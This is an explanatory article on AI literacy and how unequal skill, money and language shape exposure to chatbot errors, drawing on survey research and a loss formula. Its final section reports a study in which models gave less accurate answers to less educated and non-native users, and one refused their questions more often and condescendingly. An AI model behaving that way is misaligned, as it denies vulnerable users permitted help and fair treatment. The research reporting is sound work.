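# Unequal AI literacy and unequal exposure to AI errors and misuse

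## Digital divides, AI literacy and unequal exposure to harm

AI literacy is the ability to understand what AI systems do, use them effectively and judge their output. It has drawn attention since late 2022, when chatbots such as ChatGPT began to reach the general public. Chatbots are a form of generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound on request. Their wrong answers read as fluently as their right ones. A chatbot may, for instance, describe a court case that does not exist. Researchers call such false content, presented as fact, a hallucination. Criminals also use generative AI to deceive people with scam messages and imitated voices.

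People who understand AI less well may suffer more from its errors and misuse, but it is hard to tell whether literacy is the reason. People who understand AI well also tend to have more schooling, more money and a lawyer or doctor they can call, and any of these could protect them on its own. Researchers who studied newspapers, and later the internet, faced the same problem, and most of the concepts now in use come from them.

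### Why new information can widen gaps

In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) proposed the knowledge gap hypothesis. As more information flows into a society through the mass media, people of higher socioeconomic status pick it up faster than people of lower status, so the difference in what the two groups know tends to grow, even if neither group ends up knowing less. The researchers measured status by education and limited the claim to public affairs and science news, excluding subjects that appeal to particular audiences, such as sport and gardening.

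They gave five reasons. Educated people read and understand such material more easily. They already know more about the topic, so they notice it when it appears. They have more acquaintances to discuss it with, and they seek out more of it. Fifth, science and public affairs news ran mostly in print, which higher-status people read more, and newspapers dropped a topic once it stopped being new.

The most striking evidence came from US polls on whether people believed man would reach the moon. Among college-educated people, belief rose from under 20% in 1949 to over 80% in 1965. Among people with only a grade-school education, it had reached 38% by 1965. The gap between the groups grew from less than 20 percentage points to more than 40. However, the polls did not measure what people had read, and the college-educated group included more young people in 1965 than in 1949.

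A newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of the hypothesis in reverse, by removing a source of news. After a week without a paper, college-educated residents of the town answered 4.51 of 11 current-affairs questions correctly, against 4.07 for those with a high-school education, a gap of 0.44. In a nearby town that still had a paper, the gap was 1.08. This fits the hypothesis, since educated people would lose more information when the paper stopped. However, the second town was also richer and less industrial, and nobody had tested either town before the strike. In a 1968 experiment, 600 adults in Minneapolis and St Paul each read and retold two science articles. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had already had front-page coverage, but all the correlations were weak (0.28 at most).

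Tichenor and colleagues thought that knowledge gaps could close if publicity stayed intense for long enough, as it did around the 1969 moon landing, and they wondered whether television might help narrow them. A chatbot has some of the properties they hoped for, since it answers on demand and will repeat an explanation in simpler words as often as the user likes, which makes poor reading skills less of a disadvantage. It does much less to make up for a lack of prior knowledge. A user needs to know a little tax law to have a chance of noticing a wrong answer about tax, and otherwise has to take the answer on trust.

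### From access to skill to outcomes

Research on the internet began with a plainer inequality: some people had a computer and a connection and others did not. This is the first-level digital divide. Van Dijk and Hacker (2003), in *The Digital Divide as a Complex and Dynamic Phenomenon*, argued that politicians had fixed on hardware and missed the rest. They distinguished four kinds of access, each with its own barrier:

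- mental access, which anxiety or lack of interest can block;
- material access, meaning possession of the equipment;
- skills access;
- usage access, meaning real opportunities to do something significant with the technology.

They argued that differences in skill and use matter more as the mental and material barriers fall. A 1998 Dutch survey gave them an early sign that these inequalities have different causes. Household income was the most important factor in who owned the equipment, but it had less influence, or none, on skill and use.

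Hargittai (2002), in *Second-Level Digital Divide*, measured skill by watching a random sample of 54 internet users in a New Jersey county attempt five online tasks with no time limit. The tasks included finding tax forms and finding a site that compared presidential candidates' views on abortion. Half the participants completed all five tasks. The tax forms were found by 94%, but the political comparison by only 61%. Among those who finished everything, the slowest person took about twelve times as long as the quickest. All the participants had internet access, but they clearly did not get the same use out of it. Inequality in skill and in kind of use has since been known by Hargittai's term, the second-level digital divide.

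Her results are less informative about who lacks skill. Older people did worse, and men and women did about equally well, but performance did not vary consistently with education. Once she set aside current students, people with graduate degrees averaged 12.3 minutes on the tasks, people with college degrees 18.4 and people without a degree 12.9. The group without a degree had eight members and was younger. In larger performance tests, *Internet skills and the digital divide* later found that education was related to every kind of skill. It also found that people were mostly good at operating the internet but weaker at finding information and using it for their own purposes, a distinction that carries over well to AI.

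Time spent online turned out to be a poor measure of advantage. In a representative Dutch survey, van Deursen and van Dijk (2013, *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*) found that people with little education spent more of their spare time online than highly educated people did. That result shifted attention to what people get out of the technology. Van Deursen and Helsper (2015, *The third-level digital divide*) treated this as a separate level of the digital divide, defined as inequality in the tangible results of use, such as finding a job, saving money or dealing with a health problem.

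Harms belong at the third level too, but for years hardly anyone measured them in the adult population. Blank and Lutz (2018), in *Benefits and Harms from Internet Use*, did so with a 2013 survey of about 1,260 British internet users. Contrary to expectation, more educated people reported more harm, even after the analysis allowed for how much they used the internet. Older people did too. The model predicted the most harm for the same people it predicted would benefit most.

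This is the best evidence against the simple view that less skilled people bear the damage. Blank and Lutz suggest that educated people use a wider range of services, including banking and shopping, where more can go wrong. The six harms they counted were a virus, a misrepresented product, a request for bank details, spam, an accidental visit to a pornographic site and theft of credit card details. Most of these are encounters with trouble rather than losses. A person who deleted a fraudulent request for bank details counted as harmed, just like a person who replied. The survey also relied on self-report, so it counted only harms that respondents had noticed, and noticing them is part of being skilled. The study shows convincingly that educated people met more trouble online, but it does not show who lost more as a result.

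### Do gaps close? Points, ratios and a long dispute

Scholars disagreed from the start about how the internet would affect inequality. In *Understanding the Digital Divide*, a chapter of her 2001 book *Digital Divide*, Norris described optimists, who hoped that the internet would reduce the old inequality between information-rich and information-poor, and pessimists, who thought it would reinforce it. The optimistic forecast, called normalization, is that gaps between social groups close as use spreads, while the rival forecast, called stratification, is that they persist.

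Part of the disagreement is about which of two common measures of the difference between groups to use. The point gap is one group's rate minus the other's, in percentage points, and the ratio gap is one rate divided by the other. One gap can grow while the other shrinks. In an invented example, a technology spreads through two groups, and the odds of use (users divided by non-users) are always five times as high in the more educated group.

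| Stage of spread | Less educated who use it | More educated who use it | Point gap | Ratio of users | Ratio of non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 2% | 9.3% | 7.3 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| Middle | 30% | 68.2% | 38.2 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Late | 90% | 97.8% | 7.8 | 1.1 | 4.6 |

The percentage-point gap in use between more and less educated people grows and then shrinks, while the ratio of their usage rates falls throughout. But less educated people go from being about as likely as more educated people to be non-users to being nearly five times as likely. The table therefore supports either an optimistic or a pessimistic reading, depending on the measure. It also makes the moon polls less striking, because the point gap usually widens for a while when an idea starts near zero.

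Watanabe (2026), in *Is the education gap in generative AI use smaller than the internet's*, used European survey data to test the dispute. He matched each country's rate of generative AI use in 2025 to the year when about the same share of its people had used the internet, then compared the education gaps at those two times. He could match sixteen countries. The median gap in use between people with high and low education was 28.6 percentage points for generative AI and 56.4 for the internet, and the median ratio between the two groups' rates of use was about 2.8 for generative AI and 3.9 for the internet. The gap in percentage points was smaller for AI in 15 of the 16 countries.

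Malta shows why both the percentage-point gap and the ratio are needed. In 2007, 91.6% of highly educated Maltese used the internet, compared with 28.4% of the least educated. In 2025, 71.5% of the first group and 14.9% of the second used generative AI. The AI divide is therefore narrower than the earlier internet divide in percentage points (56.6 against 63.2) but wider as a ratio (4.8 against 3.2). Portugal has the same pattern.

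The overall finding supports normalization, within limits that Watanabe acknowledges. The method drops most of the countries where the internet spread early, including Germany, France and Sweden. Europeans are also better educated than they were twenty years ago. In the seven or eight countries where he could match the technologies while accounting for this, the point gap had shrunk by about 10 or 11 points instead of 28. The result for ratios failed some of his checks. Later technologies also do not automatically spread more evenly. Internet banking had a larger ratio gap than the internet itself in 12 of 15 countries.

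More important, he measured only who uses the tools. Van Dijk and Hacker expected gaps in possession to close, at least because ownership among the better-off would eventually have little room to rise. They predicted lasting inequality in skill and in how people use the technology, which counting users cannot test. Access to AI could therefore normalize while skill remains stratified.

### AI literacy and the judging of answers

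The definition of AI literacy is not fully settled. A common starting point is a 2020 paper by Duri Long and Brian Magerko. Savoldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides*, draw on it to describe literacy as the ability to understand AI technologies, engage with them critically and use them effectively, at work and in private life. They add that there is no conclusive definition for generative AI in particular. Their own definition combines functional literacy, which is enough to get a useful result, with critical literacy, which covers the systems' limits.

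Skill in using AI and skill in judging its output do not always go together. A person may write excellent prompts and believe every answer, while someone who distrusts chatbots for good reasons may hardly be able to use one. Many surveys ask people to rate their own knowledge, so someone who overrates it will score as literate. The ability to judge output matters most for exposure to harm, and it is also the hardest to measure with a questionnaire.

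Morisco (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Knowledge Gap Perspective*, builds a theory on that ability. Earlier systems mainly retrieved published information, so inequality arose from differences in people's ability to access and find it. Generative systems produce the information, often with no identifiable source for a given statement, so the user's task shifts from finding information to evaluating it. Morisco concludes that a new kind of knowledge gap may open between people who question what they receive and people who accept it, and he assumes that more educated people will question more.

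Morisco's argument is purely theoretical, and he acknowledges that prior knowledge and digital competence, which he does not examine in detail, may matter as well as education. The gap is also older than he suggests. By the end of the 1990s, van Dijk's definition of digital skill already included selecting and processing information from an overabundance of sources. However, the evidence available to the reader has changed. A web page has a publisher, a date and a certain look, which help a sceptical reader judge it, while a chatbot's paragraph has few such marks. Chatbots that link to their sources restore some of them for users who follow the links. Researchers could test the assumption about education by giving people a mixture of right and wrong answers and seeing who accepts the wrong ones, an error known as over-reliance.

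### Counting what an error costs

Even if Morisco is right about who checks, people who check less do not necessarily lose more. They might use AI rarely, or only for trivial things. The formula below is only a way to keep these possibilities separate, and it does not come from a published study.

**Expected yearly loss = N × e × (1 − c) × L**

N is the number of AI answers a person acts on, or is about to act on, in a year. The share of those answers that are wrong is e. The chance that someone catches an error in time is c, so the chance that it goes uncaught is 1 − c. L is the average loss from an uncaught error.

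One hypothetical person, A, uses AI constantly, checks its output well and has savings. Another, B, uses it occasionally, seldom checks its output, and turns to it on matters where a mistake is expensive.

| | Person A | Person B | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers acted on or about to be (N) | 200 | 60 | 0.3 |
| Share wrong (e) | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Chance that an error slips through (1 − c) | 20% | 60% | 3 |
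| Average loss from an uncaught error (L) | $50 | $150 | 3 |
| Expected yearly loss | $100 | $432 | 4.32 |

A gets ten wrong answers in the year, catches eight and loses $50 on each of the other two, for a total of $100. B gets only 4.8 wrong answers on average, but misses 2.88 of them and loses $150 on each, for a total of $432. B therefore loses more than four times as much as A despite using AI less than a third as much. The ratio of their losses is 0.3 × 1.6 × 3 × 3 = 4.32, where the factors are B's use of AI, error rate, share of errors missed and loss per missed error, each relative to A's. The average loss per answer is 50 cents for A and $7.20 for B.

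The choice of measure also matters when comparing catch rates. B catches errors half as often as A (40% against 80%), but losses come from the errors that slip through, and B misses errors three times as often as A (60% against 20%).

If B caught errors as well as A does, B's loss would fall from $432 to $144. It would also fall to $144 if B instead had A's financial cushion, and to $270 if B instead had A's rate of wrong answers. These savings of $288, $288 and $162 add up to more than B's entire loss, because each improvement leaves less for the others to save. Literacy therefore does not account for a fixed percentage of the gap between A and B, and the most one can state is the factor by which each improvement reduces the loss.

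The formula ignores the gains from AI and the time that checking takes. By its measure, a person who rejected every answer would lose nothing, even though they would be rejecting many correct answers (under-reliance). The formula also covers only people who act on AI answers, but a cloned voice on the telephone can be used to steal money from someone who has never used a chatbot.

### What literacy could change, and how one would know

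Literacy affects c most directly, because a person who knows that chatbots invent references will look one up before relying on it. It may also lower e by helping people ask clearer questions and judge which tasks suit the tool. It could raise or lower N, since understanding makes some people cautious and gives others the confidence to use AI for everything. This could reconcile a protective effect of skill with the British survey, since skilled people may run into more trouble because they do more online, but still lose less each time.

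Money, language and institutions affect how often people get wrong answers from AI, how often they catch them, and how much harm the uncaught errors do. The rate of wrong answers depends on which model a person can afford and may depend on the language they write in, and a company can lower it for everybody overnight. The catch rate depends partly on having time to check and someone knowledgeable to ask. Literacy barely affects the harm from uncaught errors. A $150 mistake hurts someone with no savings more than someone with plenty, and the size of the loss often depends on whether a bank refunds the payment or a court lets a person correct a filing.

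Most studies in this field compare people at a single moment, which makes it hard to distinguish causes from correlations. Savoldi and colleagues found that training in AI was the main predictor of purposeful use among the Italians they surveyed, but people with a purpose in mind may be the ones who seek training. They also describe literacy as a resource shaped by education and access to places of learning. Education may protect people through literacy, by teaching them to question what they read. If so, an analysis that holds literacy constant will underestimate how much education matters.

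Better evidence would come from comparing people of similar income and schooling whose AI literacy differs on a performance test, not just in self-ratings. If literacy protects people, the more literate should miss fewer errors. If they are harmed less only because each error does them less harm, the explanation is money or help. A randomised trial would be stronger still. Researchers would teach one group, leave a similar group untaught, and some months later count how many wrong answers each group had acted on and measure the resulting harm. Scores on a quiz about AI would be a poor substitute. If training raised those scores without reducing the number of missed errors, that would count against the literacy explanation.

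## Who understands AI and who uses it

Many surveys measure AI literacy through self-ratings, in which people mark how strongly they agree with a statement, such as that they can pick the best AI tool for a given task. This method is quick and cheap, and it probably captures confidence well. It is a weaker measure of knowledge, because people need to know something about AI to recognize what they don't know.

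### Self-ratings and knowledge tests

*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a small example of how measuring AI literacy by questionnaire can go wrong. Before an experiment on AI advice, 121 people in the United States and Britain answered eight literacy items on a scale from 1 to 7. On seven items, a higher number meant more literacy. The eighth was reversed, asking participants whether they were *never* alert to privacy and security when using AI. Questionnaire designers include reversed items partly to catch people who agree with everything. After the researchers flipped the scores on this item so that disagreeing counted as literate, its correlation with the sum of the other seven was only 0.19. Fifteen participants (12%) had agreed strongly, with a 6 or a 7, that they were never alert.

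Park and colleagues note that negatively worded items often produce results like this. Some of the fifteen probably missed the word "never", and if so, they may have skimmed the other items too. Others may have meant their answer, which would show that a person can claim to be skilled with AI while paying no attention to where their data go. One odd item in a small study does not discredit self-rating in general, but nobody would have noticed a problem if all eight items had been worded in the same direction.

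The scale has other weaknesses. One item measures how often the person uses generative AI, so frequent users score as more literate by definition, and a finding that literate people use AI more would be partly circular. No item requires participants to judge an actual AI answer. Participants still rated themselves generously. Without the reversed item, the average was 5.17, and only 38 of the 121 averaged below 5.

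*The artificial intelligence divide* (Wang, Boerman and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,088 people in the Netherlands about AI that recommends news and entertainment. It tested their knowledge with four true-or-false statements, including the claim that news and entertainment sites show everyone the same content. To measure skill, it asked them to rate themselves from 1 to 5 on six abilities, such as finding the setting that turns personalisation off.

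The self-ratings and test scores correlated at 0.34, so each accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the other. Some mismatch is expected, since a person can understand how recommendations work without ever having looked for the settings. Still, ranking these people by self-rating would produce quite a different order from ranking them by test score.

The test was also crude. More than a third of respondents (38.5%) got all four statements right, so it could not separate informed respondents from experts. Respondents could answer that they did not know, which counted as wrong, and the introduction discouraged guessing. Someone who guessed at random anyway would get two right on average.

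### Who scores low

Wang and colleagues sorted their respondents with latent class analysis, a statistical method that looks for clusters of people with similar answers. It produced five groups, based on knowledge, self-rated skill and attitude to AI.

| Group | Share of sample | Correct answers (of 4) | Self-rated skill (1–5) | Attitude to AI (1–5) | Low education | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
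| Average users | 44% | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 16% | 49 |
| Expert advocates | 25% | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 9% | 42 |
| Expert sceptics | 15% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.0 | 22% | 56 |
| Unskilled sceptics | 9% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 42% | 62 |
| Neutral unskilled | 7% | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.6 | 42% | 58 |

The unskilled sceptics and the neutral unskilled, together about 16% of the sample, rated themselves almost as low as possible on every skill. They were older than the rest, and far more of them had at most a secondary education. Compared with highly educated people, those with low education had 3.4 times the odds of being unskilled sceptics rather than average users, and 2.5 times the odds of being neutral unskilled.

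Those odds come from a model that controls for age, sex and privacy skills. Privacy skills, such as knowing how to delete a browsing history, are arguably part of the same general competence, so controlling for them may also remove some of education's influence. The raw counts give odds of about 5.4 and 3.6, although some of that difference is due to age.

The names of the groups can mislead. The expert sceptics were not significantly more knowledgeable or skilled than the average users, but they disliked AI recommendations as much as the scale allowed. The neutral unskilled knew more than their name suggests. They answered 2.2 statements correctly, against 2.8 for the average users, and the two groups differed much more in how they rated their own skills. The unskilled sceptics scored lower than they would have by guessing at random, probably because they often said they didn't know, rather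 than because they held firm false beliefs and chose wrong answers.

When the researchers repeated the analysis on a second survey of 1,425 people, they found the two unskilled groups and the expert sceptics again, but not the other two. The evidence is therefore stronger for an older, less educated group with little grasp of AI than for the division into five. However, both surveys date from 2021, before ChatGPT, and show who did not understand recommendation systems. The same people might struggle with chatbots, but that is only a reasonable guess.

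More recent evidence on chatbots comes from Italy, where Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 1,906 adults in mid-2025. Respondents rated their own abilities by responding to statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). Across six statements about competence with language technologies, chatbot users under 35 averaged 0.36 and those aged 65 or over averaged −0.22. On the statement that they could recognise errors, users under 55 averaged about 0.55, while those aged 65 or over averaged −0.10 and were the only age group with a negative average.

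There is some reason to think that older people's low ratings of their own AI literacy are at least partly accurate, because the groups that scored lowest on the Dutch test were also the oldest. There is more reason to suspect that women underrate themselves. In the Italian survey, training was associated with a smaller increase in self-rated literacy among women than among men. Savoldi and colleagues also cite older research in which women rated their online abilities lower than men did but did not always perform worse.

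They also asked chatbot users whether they had ever come across errors or biased examples in the output, which comes closer to measuring judgement. About 40% said they had, 24% were unsure, and more than a third said they had not. Some of this last group may have used a chatbot only a few times, but some of the regular users among them had probably received a wrong answer without noticing.

The Italian respondents were volunteers who found the survey through newspapers, social media and messaging groups. Graduates made up 69% of them, compared with about 15% of the Italian population. Savoldi and colleagues argue that this makes their findings conservative, because if literacy is modest in such an educated group, it is probably lower in the country as a whole. This argument is convincing for average literacy but less so for the differences between groups, since non-graduates who volunteer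 for a long questionnaire about language technology are unlikely to be typical.

### Who uses chatbots

The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, recruits its survey panel from a random sample of addresses, which avoids the worst of this problem. But only about 3% of the people it approaches answer a given survey, so Pew has to weight the results to match the population. In February 2026 it surveyed 5,119 adults. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 49% of them used chatbots, and about a quarter did so every day.

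| Group | Ever use a chatbot | Have heard a lot about chatbots | Have heard nothing about them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 66% | 5% |
| Ages 30–49 | 61% | 52% | 7% |
| Ages 50–64 | 42% | 35% | 11% |
| Ages 65 and over | 23% | 20% | 30% |
| Lower income | 41% | 36% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 44% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 59% | 4% |
| Men | 50% | 48% | 10% |
| Women | 47% | 38% | 15% |

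Chatbot use varies most by age. The youngest adults are almost three times as likely to use a chatbot as the oldest, a gap of 43 percentage points. Upper-income adults are 1.6 times as likely to use one as lower-income adults, a gap of 25 points. Pew adjusts income for household size and local prices. For a household of three, the lower group has less than $51,900 a year and the upper group more than $155,600.

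Lack of awareness explains little of the difference in chatbot use by age and income, even though 30% of people over 65 have heard nothing about chatbots. Assuming that people who have heard nothing about chatbots don't use them, about 33% of the oldest group and 69% of the youngest are users among those who have heard at least something, still a gap of more than 36 points. Under the same assumption, the income gap falls only from 25 points to about 18. Most of the difference is therefore among people who know that chatbots exist.

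These simple percentages do not separate income from age or education. Savoldi and colleagues tried to do so in Italy, using a statistical model that includes all these factors at once. The odds of using a chatbot were 1.7 times as high for graduates as for non-graduates, and also 1.7 times as high for people who placed themselves in a higher socioeconomic bracket as for those in a lower one. Income and education thus each seem to matter when the other is held constant.

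The strongest predictor of chatbot use was experience with older language tools, such as machine translation and voice assistants. Each additional type of tool a person had used, out of five, multiplied the odds of using chatbots by about 1.9. Yet adding this experience to the model only lowered the odds ratio for graduates from 1.72 to 1.63. If familiarity with technology were the main reason graduates use chatbots more, the ratio should have fallen much further.

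Pew also found that 70% of Asian Americans used chatbots, compared with 46% to 49% of white, Hispanic and Black Americans. That difference remained after Pew accounted for sex, age, income and education. Its Asian sample includes only English speakers.

Men and women in the United States now use chatbots at nearly the same rate. According to Pew Research Center's *The gender gap in AI*, 39% of men and 28% of women used them in 2024, and men's lead has since shrunk from 11 points to 3. The question's wording changed, so the comparison over time is a little uncertain, but the gender gap in internet use closed earlier in much the same way.

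Men use chatbots more often than women. Among all adults, 27% of men and 20% of women use them daily, or about 54% of male users and 43% of female users. Roughly 44% of male users and 32% of female users say they are very or extremely confident with chatbots, though these self-ratings may partly reflect differences in modesty.

In Italy, women had 60% lower odds of using a chatbot than men, after adjustment for age, education and income. The gap was about 5 percentage points among people under 35 and 17 points among those over 65. It is unclear how much of the contrast with the United States is real, because the Italian survey took place some months earlier, when the gap may have been closing, and its participants volunteered. The Pew figures represent a whole population better, but they cover only the United States.

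### What people use chatbots for, and why others do not

Chatbot users may do very different things with the technology. In the Italian survey, work or study made up 60% of graduates' activities and 44% of non-graduates'. Graduates were also more likely to write to the chatbot in English at least sometimes (57% against 38%), and several respondents thought that English produced more reliable answers. About half of the users had never had any training in the technology, even informal. Users with training typically used a chatbot for six different activities, compared with four for those without.

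Savoldi and colleagues found that users over 65 turned to chatbots for information more often than younger adults did, while people over 55 used them less for writing and for ideas. Older Italians also stood out for seeking medical advice. In the United States, too, 20% of people over 65 search for information with a chatbot and only 23% use one at all, so nearly all older users must use it for this purpose. In the formula for expected loss, older users have a small N, the number of answers they act on, but a relatively large share of those answers may be factual claims on serious subjects. They also trust themselves least to recognise an error, which could make them careful or leave them helpless, and a survey of this kind cannot show which.

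Most people who do not use chatbots seem content not to. Six in ten of the American non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and worries about privacy and accuracy came next. Fewer than a third said that not knowing how to use chatbots was a major reason. About 70% thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

The Italian non-users were more divided. About 60% stayed away by choice or because they saw no use for chatbots, while 40% did not know about them or how to use them. Of those who lacked this knowledge, 70% said that help understanding and using chatbots would make them more likely to start. Of those who stayed away by choice, 32% were not interested under any conditions.

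Someone who avoids chatbots because they make mistakes has understood something important about them, so non-use does not always show a lack of literacy. Such a person may miss some benefits but is not exposed to errors in answers they never request. The older idea of a digital divide better fits the 40% of Italian non-users who did not know about chatbots or could not use them, because what keeps them out is an obstacle that somebody could remove.

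### How the education gap compares with the internet's

Pew's report does not break down chatbot use by education, but Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publishes such figures for Europe. Watanabe reports from Eurostat data that in 2025, 49.0% of highly educated people in the EU had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 25.7% of those with a medium level of education and 22.3% of those with a low level.

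Generative AI use is much higher among people with higher education, but differs little between those with medium and low education. The second gap looks small partly because the survey covers people aged 16 to 74 and classifies them by the education they have completed, so a seventeen-year-old still at school counts as having low education. Young people use generative AI more than any other age group, at 63.8% of those aged 16 to 24, and this raises the average for the low group. In Czechia, 47% of people with low education used it, compared with 35% of the whole population. Among adults in their fifties who left school early, use is almost certainly well below the low group's average of 22.3%.

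Watanabe used the same data to match each country's AI use in 2025 to a year when its internet use was similar. Comparing the two technologies in the same year would have made no sense, because nearly everyone is now online, which leaves little room for a gap. In Spain, for example, 37.9% of people used generative AI in 2025, and the closest match was 2003, when 36.6% were online. He would have left Spain out if no year had come within 5 percentage points.

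| Spain | Internet, 2003 | Generative AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 36.6% | 37.9% |
| Low education | 14.9% | 20.2% |
| High education | 71.2% | 50.6% |
| Point gap | 56.3 | 30.4 |
| Ratio | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Across the 16 countries with a match, the median point gap was about half as large for AI as for the internet. Watanabe then calculated how often chance would produce such a consistent pattern. Measured as ratios, the AI gap differed from the internet gap in the same direction in 13 of the 16 countries. If the AI gap were equally likely to be larger or smaller in each country, at least 13 would agree in direction about once in 47 tries. For point gaps, 15 of the 16 countries agreed, which would happen by chance about once in 1,900 tries.

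The result for ratios is fragile because it depends on having all sixteen countries. In five of them, the matched year was the first with internet data, so Watanabe could not check earlier years. This matters mainly for Estonia, where more people already used the internet in that year than used AI in 2025, and an earlier year might have matched better. Without those five, the ratio was smaller for AI in 9 of 11 countries, which chance would produce about once in 15 tries, too often to meet the usual standard. That is almost the same proportion as the 13 of 16 in the full set, so the test failed mainly because fewer countries were left, not because the pattern weakened. The pattern did weaken somewhat, to 7 of 10 countries, under a stricter rule that required the two rates to be within 2.5 points of each other.

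Ratios also become erratic when one of the rates is close to zero. In Romania in 2006, 1.7% of people with low education and 65.8% of those with high education used the internet, a ratio of almost 39. If the first figure had been 2.7%, the ratio would have dropped to 24, while the gap would have narrowed only from 64.1 to 63.1 percentage points. Using the median stops a case like Romania from dominating the overall result, but it does not make the individual ratios more reliable.

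The result for the point gap was much more robust. The gap was smaller for AI in all 11 countries that remained after the first check and in 9 of the 10 that met the stricter rule. Watanabe also reran the comparison for people aged 25 to 54, which leaves out most students, and for people aged 55 to 74. The AI gap was smaller in all 12 countries he could match for the younger group and in all 18 for the older group, by a median of about 20 points in each group.

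It is less clear how much narrower the education gap is for AI than it was for the internet. In the Spanish table, the rate for highly educated people is about 20 points lower for AI than it was for the internet, and the rate for people with low education is only 5 points higher, yet the overall rates are nearly equal. The overall rates can match more easily because more people now have degrees. To allow for this, Watanabe recalculated each country's past internet use as if its people had already had today's level of education, then looked for matching years again. Such adjustments cut the estimated narrowing from 28 points to 10 or 11, but the smaller figure is rather uncertain because so few countries are left to compare.

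The sixteen countries are Austria, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Czechia, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, North Macedonia, Portugal, Romania, Slovenia, Spain and Turkey. Because of the matching method, they are all countries where AI has spread relatively far compared with the early internet. Eurostat's internet figures begin in 2002, and a country can be matched only if its internet use in that year or soon afterwards was still low enough to resemble its AI use in 2025. In twelve EU countries, including Germany, Italy, Poland and the Netherlands, it was already too high. This could be because people there adopted the internet early or because they have been slow to adopt AI. Nobody knows whether the education gap has narrowed in the countries that could not be matched.

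This also limits what the odds of one in 47 or one in 1,900 can mean, since they treat the countries as independent cases. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are neighbours and may well resemble each other because they share much of their history. Watanabe acknowledges this, and also that he expected a smaller gap and had seen some of the figures before he did the analysis. But he published the data and code, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

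A different method gives a less hopeful answer. Bick, Blandin and Deming, whose work Watanabe mentions, compared the early spread of generative AI in the United States with that of the personal computer, counting from the launch of each, and found very similar patterns by education. Both findings can be true. Generative AI spread quickly, so the same number of years after launch, it is at a different point in the rise and fall of the education gap than a slower technology was. The studies also cover different groups and technologies, since one looks at computers among American workers and the other at the internet in mostly southern and eastern European countries. The safest conclusion is that the education gap in AI use is large, but in some countries smaller than the gap in internet use once was.

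### Which products people use

People who use AI equally often may get answers of different quality, depending on the product they use. ChatGPT is the most common in the United States. Gottfried and colleagues report that 44% of adults use it, with higher use among those under 50 (57%) than among those aged 50 or over (28%). About a quarter of adults use Google's Gemini, and smaller shares use Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI.

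The same share of men and women use ChatGPT, but men are more likely to use most of the other chatbots: Gemini (29% of men against 20% of women), Copilot (22% against 13%), Grok (11% against 4%) and Claude (9% against 4%). Male chatbot users use an average of about 2.6 of the seven brands in the survey, and female users about 2.2. These averages come from adding up the shares of each sex that use each brand and dividing by the share that uses any chatbot. Some of the difference may come from work rather than taste, since many offices supply Copilot with their other Microsoft software.

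Using several chatbots could help people notice errors. If two chatbots give conflicting answers to the same question, a person can tell that at least one is wrong without knowing the subject. This does not work when both make the same mistake. The survey also did not measure whether people compare answers this way or just use different products for different tasks.

The brand is a poor guide to quality, because companies offer more than one model under the same name and often reserve the most capable for paying customers. Pew's brand figures don't separate ChatGPT subscribers from people with free accounts, so they cannot show whether richer people, who use chatbots more, also get better answers. To find out, researchers would have to record people's incomes and which versions they use, then test those versions on the same questions. If the paid versions made far fewer mistakes on the things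 people actually ask about, higher income would mean a lower error rate (e in the formula) whatever the user's literacy. A difference mainly in specialised tasks such as programming would matter much less for someone asking about a tax form.

Many people also read AI answers without having chosen an AI product. Search engines now place AI-written summaries above their ordinary results, and 60% of American adults told Pew that they read them. Another 10% were not sure whether they did. Since only 49% use chatbots, at least 11% of adults read the summaries but do not use a chatbot. A survey that counts only chatbot users misses these people, although they too may act on a wrong answer, and some may not know that AI wrote it.

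## How answer quality varies with who is asking

Two people can ask the same chatbot the same question and get answers of different quality. The chatbot may have or infer information about one of them, or one of them may write more clearly or in a language that the model handles better. Any of these could change the share of answers that are wrong (e in the formula for expected loss) before the user has had a chance to catch a mistake. The remedies differ, because a person can learn to ask a clearer question but cannot change how little Icelandic a model was trained on.

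### What the model knows about the user

The best-known experiment is now mainly of historical interest. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three large language models (LLMs): GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Each model answered 1,817 multiple-choice questions, both on their own and after each short biography of an imaginary user. The biographies varied the user's education, command of English and country of origin. The set had 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a collection of science exam questions.

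On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when the prompt included no user biography. The effect was weaker on the science questions, where Claude clearly did worse for less educated users but GPT-4's small decline could have been chance. Users who were both less educated and non-native speakers generally fared worst. Country alone mattered less. Among highly educated users, GPT-4 and Llama 3 did about equally well for American, Iranian and Chinese users, while Claude did worse for Iranian users and better for Chinese users than with no biography.

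Claude also refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions asked with no biography. The other two models refused these users no more often than anyone else. When the researchers read the refusals, they judged 43.74% of Claude's replies to less educated users to be condescending or mocking. In one, Claude declined because the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

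A refusal harms users differently from a wrong answer, because they at least know to look elsewhere. In the formula, a refusal lowers N, the number of answers acted on, but doesn't change e. Poole-Dayan and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of all questions answered correctly, so some of Claude's lost accuracy comes from refusals rather than wrong answers.

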